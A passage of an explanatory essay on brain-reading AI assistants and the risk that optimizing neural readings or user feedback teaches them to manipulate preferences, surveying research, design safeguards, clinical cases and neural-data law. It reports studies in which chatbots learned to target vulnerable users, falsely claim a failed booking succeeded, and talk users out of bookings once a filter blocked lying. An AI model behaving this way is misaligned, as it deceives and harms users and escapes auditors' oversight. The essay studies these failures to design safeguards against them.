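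Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The AI would then do nothing in both Bob's and Diana's cases. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often lead to inaction in real life too. They would instead let AI influence preferences within limits. One limit is that people should not look back with too much regret, but the converted Bob has no regrets, so that limit alone would not protect him. Kanwal and Tran also want a limit on manipulation, which again requires a way to recognize manipulation.

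### Removing the reward for changing someone

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to ensure that an AI gains nothing by changing preferences, so they don't have to say which preferences are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate action could easily harm it, and they give people's political beliefs as a possible example.

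In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score each action as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing because the person would still be blocking it, so the agent goes the long way.

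The same method would protect Bob. With his normal preferences held fixed, conspiracy theories score −100 and showing nothing scores 10. In the causal diagram, this removes the path from the assistant through preferences to the reading but keeps the path through the dinner. The designers have to estimate what the person's preferences would have been without the AI's influence. They can simulate a trusted alternative system, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze the preferences as they are now.

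This is probably the best formal answer to the problem, but it has several limits. Experiments alone can't measure how much of an action's effect came through a particular causal path, except for effects over a single time step. To measure that over longer periods, designers need further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than in someone's home.

The method also removes only the incentive to change people, and people may change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation where users grew more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

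A brain-reading assistant adds two difficulties. First, a headset records the user's brain as it is now, not as it would have been without the assistant. To hold preferences fixed, developers would have to replace the live reading with a prediction from a model of the user's earlier responses. Second, if developers blocked the path through beliefs to prevent false price labels, the assistant would also gain nothing by truthfully telling the user that a dish contains peanuts, because the block would cover true and false beliefs alike.

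### Language models that learned whom to manipulate

Experiments with language models suggest that this kind of incentive has real effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation with something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

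| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip, with a faulty booking tool | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user's good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
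| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users responding this way. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions contained no mention of gullibility. It encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such targeting is hard to catch. If auditors read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users, there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none of them are vulnerable.

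Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change in the trained models, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

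No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation but not how often it would in a commercial product. But a brain-reading assistant could have better information about who is susceptible than these chatbots did, because it would see each user's response to every message. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator judging its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. This favors Donoso's plan to record only raters over an assistant that learns from its own user.

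Newer experiments have measured AI influence on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards that also favored one side.

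The model changed what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed. Counting such tactics in an assistant's messages would therefore be a poor way to estimate their effect. These studies tested a model instructed to influence people, so they don't show whether training on user feedback would lead it to manipulate them without being told to. The measured changes could also include the effects of honest argument.

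### Four checks

Since the reading can't reveal its own cause, developers would need other evidence. Four checks seem worth trying:

- **Endorsement after full disclosure.** Tell the user exactly what the assistant did, and ask whether they approve.
- **Persistence.** Stop the influence, and see whether the user still values the thing.
- **Agreement with other measures.** Compare the reading with evidence that the assistant was not trying to improve, such as blind tastings, sleep or later regret.
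- **Inspection of the causal path.** Examine what the assistant did, and test which part of it raised the reading.

The table applies them to four cases. The entries are judgments about what would probably happen, not test results.

| | Good meal | False price label | Craving-inducing message | Electrode that lifts mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Yes | Usually no, though some drinkers may not mind | No when calm, perhaps yes during the craving | Perhaps yes, because of the current |
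| Persistence | Yes, the user orders it again | Not in a blind tasting, but the false belief may last | Usually no, but repeated cues may leave a lasting urge | Usually no |
| Other measures | Agree | Enjoyment agrees, blind tastings do not | Purchases agree, later regret does not | Reported mood agrees, daily life may not |
| Causal path | Food | False belief | Urge set off by a cue | Current in the brain |

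The good meal passes every check, and each of the other three cases raises at least one warning. But only the last row clearly separates all four cases, and its entries describe the cases without rating them as good or bad.

Disclosure works well for the price label because learning the true price removes the false belief. It works less well when the influence has changed the person who answers, as with the patients who had electrodes. Alice, for example, might approve of everything her assistant did. Asking permission beforehand avoids that problem, but then Diana refuses the nudge she would later be glad of. If the assistant explains what it did, it can choose an explanation that wins approval.

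Checking whether an effect persists can wrongly reject a good change or accept a bad one. A depression treatment may help only while the current is on, and a craving may outlast the messages that created it. The check also can't distinguish Bob from Diana, since both return to their earlier preferences once the AI stops.

Other measures are most useful when they are hard for the assistant to influence and closely related to what matters to the person. The trial of the binge-eating implant used binge counts and body weight in this way. Less relevant measures can miss harm, as in the language model experiments, where chatbots passed tests for flattery and toxicity while encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves. Even a good measure becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose which version of the assistant to release.

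Inspecting the path is the most informative of the four when there is a single, identifiable act to examine. Developers could hide the price label on randomly chosen evenings to measure how much it adds to the reading, and they could check the label against a receipt. Inspection is much harder after a year of conversation, because each message may have affected how the user responded to the next.

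A home assistant could reasonably treat a failure on any check as a reason to stop and involve a person. This would cause false alarms, including for some good medical treatments, but a doctor could review those. The checks would be less reliable at catching influence that the user has come to approve of.

### Education, therapy and the clear cases

Defenders of the proposal can fairly reply that this standard is too strict. Teachers and therapists change people's preferences on purpose, and few people think that is wrong in itself. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to develop values such as fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing. People can usually tell a good teacher from a con artist without an agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without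 a theory of whose preferences count.

This reply is convincing for clear cases, which include most dinners. Developers can forbid an assistant to invent prices, edit the decoder or put stimulants in the curry without first settling the philosophical questions.

Users' objections are a weaker safeguard against manipulation when the influence is gradual. Suppose each week's menu makes the user prefer food 1% saltier than the week before. Nobody would object to any single week's change, but after a year the user would prefer food about 68% saltier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system slowly shapes people's wishes to suit its own objectives and then appears to be serving those wishes.

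Teaching and therapy also have outside checks that a private assistant may lack. Parents, examiners and other students can see what a teacher does, and professional bodies can discipline a therapist. An assistant that adapts to one user may treat that user in a way nobody else sees.

Even a good purpose doesn't rule out manipulation. Diana's trainer seems benign, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a fitness assistant, trained to maximize engagement, that might hide the risks of excessive exercise or exploit worries about body image. An observer would see both encouraging a reluctant person to work out.

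The most serious limit is that optimization changes the mix of cases. If developers block the clear cases of manipulation, the assistant can still gain from the unclear ones, so training pushes it toward them. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a filter stopped the chatbot from lying that it had booked the trip. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

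## Brain measurements as evidence rather than as a target

The chatbot talked users out of their trips because training rewarded the feedback it got. An assistant that did not maximize a brain reading would have no such reason to raise one, and its developers could still use the reading as evidence about the user. Zhu takes this middle position, in which designers first defend a standard of welfare, then treat brain data as one kind of evidence about how a person decides, subject to the four conditions on measurement, modeling, criterion and use.

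Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the user will be glad of a curry. A decoder that is right 60% of the time then gives a favorable reading. This multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, raising them to 6 to 1, or about 86%. But if the assistant knows that a false price label would have raised the reading whatever the curry was like, it should keep the odds close to 4 to 1, whereas an assistant that maximized the reading would still count it in full.

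Researchers have proposed or partly built several designs that limit what a reading can do.

### An extra input to a reward model

Donoso's formula adds a brain reading, weighted by α, to human ratings, which limit the damage a misleading reading can do. Suppose an honest menu has a rating score of 8 and a brain reading of 6, while an overhyped menu has a rating score of 7 and a brain reading of 12. With α at 0.1, the honest menu wins by 8.6 to 8.2, but with α at 0.5, the overhyped one wins by 13 to 11. Even at the lower weight, a menu with a high enough reading would win, because the reading is still part of what the system maximizes.

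Another of Donoso's suggestions, weighting each rating by the rater's confidence signal, is closer to using brain data as evidence. If the signal is used only for weighting, an answer gains nothing just by making the rater feel sure. A persuasive wrong answer could still do well, though, because raters would both like it and feel sure of it.

Researchers have tried this design more than any of the others, mostly with robots. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. They used EEG from 12 people to detect error-related potentials, which are voltage changes that occur when someone notices a mistake. The robot's reward was:

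total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

Here p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error.

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

A moderate weight seemed to help and a high one seemed to hurt, perhaps because the robot became too cautious. But the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the pattern is only suggestive. The EEG also came from an existing dataset of people watching a robot, so it is unclear how well their reactions matched what the simulated arm was doing.

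In the fNIRS robot experiment, where adding the signal to the reward made little difference, Santaniello and colleagues also found that the brain data no longer helped if they introduced it after the robot's success rate had passed about 20%. This suggests that brain data may help a system more early in training than once it already performs well.

### A signal that can stop an action but never recommend one

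Developers could use a brain signal to block actions without using it to reward the assistant. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes the general approach, in which a system first removes every action that breaks a constraint, such as consent or honesty, then chooses among the rest by softer preferences. A dinner assistant might rank dishes by the user's ratings and drop any that had produced a strong brain signal of distress. It would get no reward for making a dish unusually exciting, so it would lose the main incentive to do so.

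Error-related potentials suit this role because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes, people produce them involuntarily. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot selected objects and a detected error signal corrected its behavior in real time.

Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020), in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, tested a similar signal with 16 people, eight of whom had spinal cord injuries. The participants steered a robot arm with small hand movements. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped responding to their movements and rose 5 cm. If a decoder detected an error signal, the arm came back down and the person regained control. The decoder had been trained only on data from 15 other people, yet it performed above chance for 11 of the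 16 participants. Four of the eight participants with spinal cord injuries had no clear error signal. The researchers hid false alarms from the participants, so the experiment doesn't show how disruptive those would be.

This design misses any harm that the person doesn't notice. Someone who believes a false price label won't react to the error, and a craving may feel like exactly what they want. An assistant could also learn to avoid being stopped by keeping its user drowsy or distracted.

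Letting a system retry until a brain decoder accepts its output also selects weakly for high readings. The image system that Zhang and colleagues built uses EEG only to accept or reject a picture, because decoding what the user wants changed is not yet reliable. But it keeps trying until the decoder accepts a picture or it reaches a limit. Suppose the decoder wrongly accepts 20% of bad pictures. After five bad pictures, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it has accepted at least one. Developers would need to limit the number of attempts and have the system ask the user when it reaches that limit.

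### Preferences recorded before the system can influence them

An assistant could also work from choices and brain responses recorded before the user first used it. This removes the direct reward for changing the user but, as in Bob's case, can lock in the views the user started with. Carroll and colleagues add that recording the preferences again later may not help, because the assistant may have strengthened them by then.

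*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) offers a less rigid version. It compares how a recommender changes people's preferences with how they would drift if the recommendations were random, and flags large differences for investigation. Its tests support the method when the true pattern of preference change is known. A drawback is that the method also penalizes harmless changes that aren't on the list of safe ones.

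Nobody seems to have tried this design with brain recordings. Engineers would need recordings from many days because responses to reward vary so much between sessions.

### A target range in place of a maximum

Some doctors already set brain stimulators to keep a signal within a range, and an AI assistant could do the same with a brain measurement. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a mathematical version of this approach. The user specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each, and an algorithm finds a plan whose expected outcome is in that set. Because many plans meet this requirement, the system can choose among them for safety.

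This removes the reward for extreme readings, but the guarantee covers only averages. If the acceptable range for dinners is 5 to 7, alternating between dinners that read 2 and 10 meets the target, because the average is 6. The range also doesn't restrict the assistant's methods, so the assistant could use a false price label to raise a reading from 4 to 6. The algorithm works only on simple, finite problems for which the system already has an accurate model of the world.

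Another way to avoid maximizing is to use a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of a set of ordinary options. In the earlier example of 1,000 dishes with rare recording faults, an assistant that picks the top reading has a 63% chance of choosing a faulty reading, while one that picks at random from the top ten has about a 10% chance. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this restraint when it improves itself or builds other agents.

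*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests a related method on language models. The method maximizes one objective while the others only have to reach a threshold, and the paper reports that it beat standard methods when GPT-4 judged the answers. A brain reading could be one of the objectives that only has to reach a threshold, but the paper didn't use any brain data.

### An audit measure hidden from training

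Developers could train an assistant on ratings alone and record brain activity only on randomly chosen evenings, as an audit. If ratings and signs of stress rose together, they would investigate. Training would not directly reward the assistant for distorting the stress reading, so the reading would be more likely to stay informative. The closest trial with brain data is the public-goods experiment, which used fMRI to check what people reported.

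An audit detects harm only after it has begun, and it can't detect harm that leaves no trace in the chosen signal. It also loses its value if developers keep making new versions until one passes. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An outside auditor who reported only serious failures and occasionally changed the measures would make it harder to pass through repeated attempts.

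The stop signal and the hidden audit look like the best of these designs, because neither gives the assistant a direct reason to push a reading up. They could also be combined. The assistant would use ratings to choose the dinner, a sign of distress could block that choice, and an auditor would check the results. No published project seems to have tested this combination.

### People who cannot report their preferences

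A developer can compare most users' brain readings with what they say, but some patients can't say anything. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* distinguishes between minimally conscious patients, who have some awareness of themselves and their surroundings, and locked-in patients, who are fully aware but almost completely paralyzed. Some locked-in patients can answer by moving their eyelids, but completely locked-in patients can't move at all.

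In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did. *Can she hear me?* notes that, until then, movement had been doctors' only reliable sign that a patient could follow such requests.

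The largest study of this kind covered 353 adults at six centers. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, found that 60 of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands responded on fMRI or EEG. But only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside did so on the brain tests. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

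Positive results can also be wrong. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings made when nobody had given a command. Three of the ten classified between 14% and 23% of patients as positive. For one of these, the share rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven. The other seven classified at most 7% as positive. A correction to the worst of the three cut its false positives to about 1% in new patients.

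Suppose that 20% of unresponsive patients can follow commands, and that a test detects 38% of them. If 5% of the other patients also test positive, about 66% of positive results are correct, but if 20% do, only about 32% are. Some of the 60 patients may therefore have been false positives, although the centers used various methods.

These tests detect a deliberate response to a command, not what the patient values. A few patients have used such responses to answer questions, but *Empowering the voiceless* says methods for reading answers from brain activity are "far from being established", partly because patients tire quickly. Doctors presume that patients in vegetative or minimally conscious states can't make their own medical decisions. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that a scan could in principle show that a patient can, and that the standard should be stricter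 for decisions where more is at stake.

Decoding has gone further for people who are paralyzed but alert. Donoso cites systems that reconstruct text from attempted or imagined speech. These systems are more useful than a value signal because they give people back the ability to say what they want and to object.

For a patient who can't answer at all, a value reading might be the best evidence available about some small matters, such as which music to play. It would still be poor evidence, because engineers normally fit a decoder to a person's own choices, and this patient can't make any. A decoder fitted to other people might not transfer, especially to an injured brain. It seems reasonable to use the reading alongside the family's knowledge for choices that are easy to reverse, and to stop whatever seems to cause distress. Decisions about life-sustaining treatment need much stronger evidence.

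### What the law permits in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when a system's subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques substantially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if the company did not intend the effect.

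An assistant that read its user's brain and honestly recommended dinners would not break this rule, but secretly steering a recovering alcoholic toward drink probably would. Showing a false price for a single bottle of wine might cause too little harm to break the rule, though consumer law forbids it. The Act's preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of subliminal influence and allows lawful medical treatment.

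The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban could affect Donoso's plan more directly, because paid raters are workers and Donoso suggests penalizing answers that produce signs of negative emotion in them. It is less clear whether a pure value signal counts as an emotion.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It urges governments to require explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns against using brain data to monitor employees' productivity. It also calls for better regulation of products that influence behavior or encourage addiction. The recommendation is not binding. A country that followed it could allow an adult to use a brain-reading assistant, but would have good reason to restrict an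 assistant that maximized the reading.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023, its Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought an EEG headset from Emotiv. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his brain data and told the health and customs authorities to review the device. It also held that a company needs a customer's specific consent to use their brain data for research, even if the data is anonymous. The ruling did not address what an AI system may maximize, but under it a developer in Chile would be unwise to reuse one user's dinner recordings to improve everyone's decoder without asking.

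At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws:

| State | In force since | Main rule | What it leaves open for a brain-reading assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data | Covers only data used, or meant to be used, to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Consumers can limit some uses of their neural data | Does not generally require consent in advance |
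| Montana | October 2025 | Companies need express consent to collect and use it | A user can consent to a system that maximizes a reading |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Companies need consent to process it | Covers only the central nervous system, which includes the brain |

California's definition of neural data excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data, so it probably doesn't cover a prediction of how someone's brain would respond to a menu if that prediction is based only on their past orders. None of the four laws prohibits a company from maximizing a brain reading once it has the necessary consent.

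### Agreeing in advance to be changed

Consent is a weaker safeguard when the system can change what the user would consent to. People who enter therapy or take an antidepressant agree to be changed, but they usually know roughly what the change will be. An assistant that maximized a brain reading would look for whatever change raised it. Someone who agreed to let it improve their dinners would not have given informed consent to losing their enjoyment of most other things, even if the consent form mentioned "changes in preference".

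The usual protection, the right to withdraw, would do little for the converted Bob, who wants more conspiracy theories and sees no reason to leave. But a binding agreement can be too rigid. If Alice's assistant keeps to her original request and refuses to order junk food, it may be protecting her from a moment of weakness or ignoring a sensible change of mind.

A reasonable compromise would make it easier to stop the influence than to extend it. Users would agree to particular changes for a limited time, such as three months of nudges to exercise. They could end the arrangement at any point, but could renew it only after a few weeks without the assistant. A friend or doctor could also be allowed to pause it. Under this rule, Alice could cancel her ban on junk food, perhaps after a day's delay. She might relapse, but the assistant could not hold her to an old wish forever. The weeks off would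 not undo a lasting change, so Bob might still renew if he had kept his new beliefs.

Advance consent may matter most to someone with early amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who can still speak but may later lose every means of communicating. They could record their choices and brain responses together now, giving engineers the data to fit a personal decoder. They could also say which decisions the decoder may inform. But the disease might alter the signals, and the person might change their mind after they can no longer tell anyone.
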